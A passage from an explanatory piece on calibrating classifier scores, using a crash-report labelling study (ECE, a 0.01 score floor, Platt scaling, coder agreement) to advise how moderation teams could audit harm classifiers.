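The pooled ECE was 0.023, far below the best average for any guard in the two benchmark audits, but it looks small mainly because positives are rare. The average score was 4.8%, while the true rate, based on the coders' labels, was 2.7%. The difference is 0.021, so nearly all of the ECE comes from scores that are too high overall. A test that compares the Brier score with the value the probabilities imply clearly rejected calibration.

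One cause is that Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01, and in 2.4 million answers it never returned less than 0.01. Its scores for whether a report mentions pregnancy averaged 0.012, though only 0.1% of reports scored above 0.5. About 80% of that average came from reports with the minimum score. A harm classifier with the same minimum would predict at least 100 cases of threatening hate in 10,000 messages, while OpenAI's random sample suggests about three. Rounding small scores down to zero would predict none, so classifiers need finer steps near zero for rare harms.

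Rafe and Das recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number, as temperature scaling does, and then adds another. Their pooled fit maps a score of 0.50 to about 0.31 and a score of 0.05 to about 0.004. On held-out reports, the pooled ECE fell to 0.007. Eleven questions had the 20 positive labels that Rafe and Das required for a separate fit, and ten of those improved. The other five questions had too few positives, even after sampling by score.

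The coders agreed on 99% of answers, probably because they were told to label only what a report states, not what probably happened. Disagreement was highest for hydroplaning, where 9 of 139 answers were disputed or unclear, and zero for four questions, including whether an animal was involved. Of the 49 disputed or unclear answers across all questions, 48 had scores between 0.05 and 0.95.

Rafe and Das left these answers out of their main results. Such omissions can bias a calibration test, because a middling score may be right for a case on which reviewers disagree. Here the omission made little difference, since counting the answers all as errors or all as correct kept the ECE between 0.0228 and 0.0232. Reviewers are likely to disagree more often about hate or harassment.

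The study also shows how much the source of the labels can matter. On drug involvement, Jev's kappa was 0.96 against the coders but only 0.48 against the boxes police had ticked on the crash form. The police often didn't tick the box for a factor they had described in the text.

### What a harm audit could copy

A moderation team could use much of the crash study's design. The coders worked from the same written criteria as the classifier and didn't see its scores or each other's answers. The median answer took 7.4 seconds, or about 3.4 hours in total per coder, though harmful content would probably take longer to judge.

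The team has to record each item's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because it can't reconstruct it later. It should keep every reviewer's verdict as well as the final label, so that it can test the scores against both individual verdicts and majorities. When it computes confidence intervals, it should resample whole items, as Rafe and Das did with whole reports. If it publishes the ratio of expected to observed violations for each category, it has to use the weighted number of observed violations.

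Neither study tested whether each category's score is right given all the others, but the same kind of sample could support a kernel test. A category can contribute to the test statistic for any pair of items where reviewers labelled it on both. The team would multiply each contribution by both items' weights, and large weights would make the result very noisy. In the self-harm example, a pair of low-scoring messages would count about 980,000 times (990 × 990) as much as a pair of high-scoring ones, so the team would need far more labels in the lowest range.
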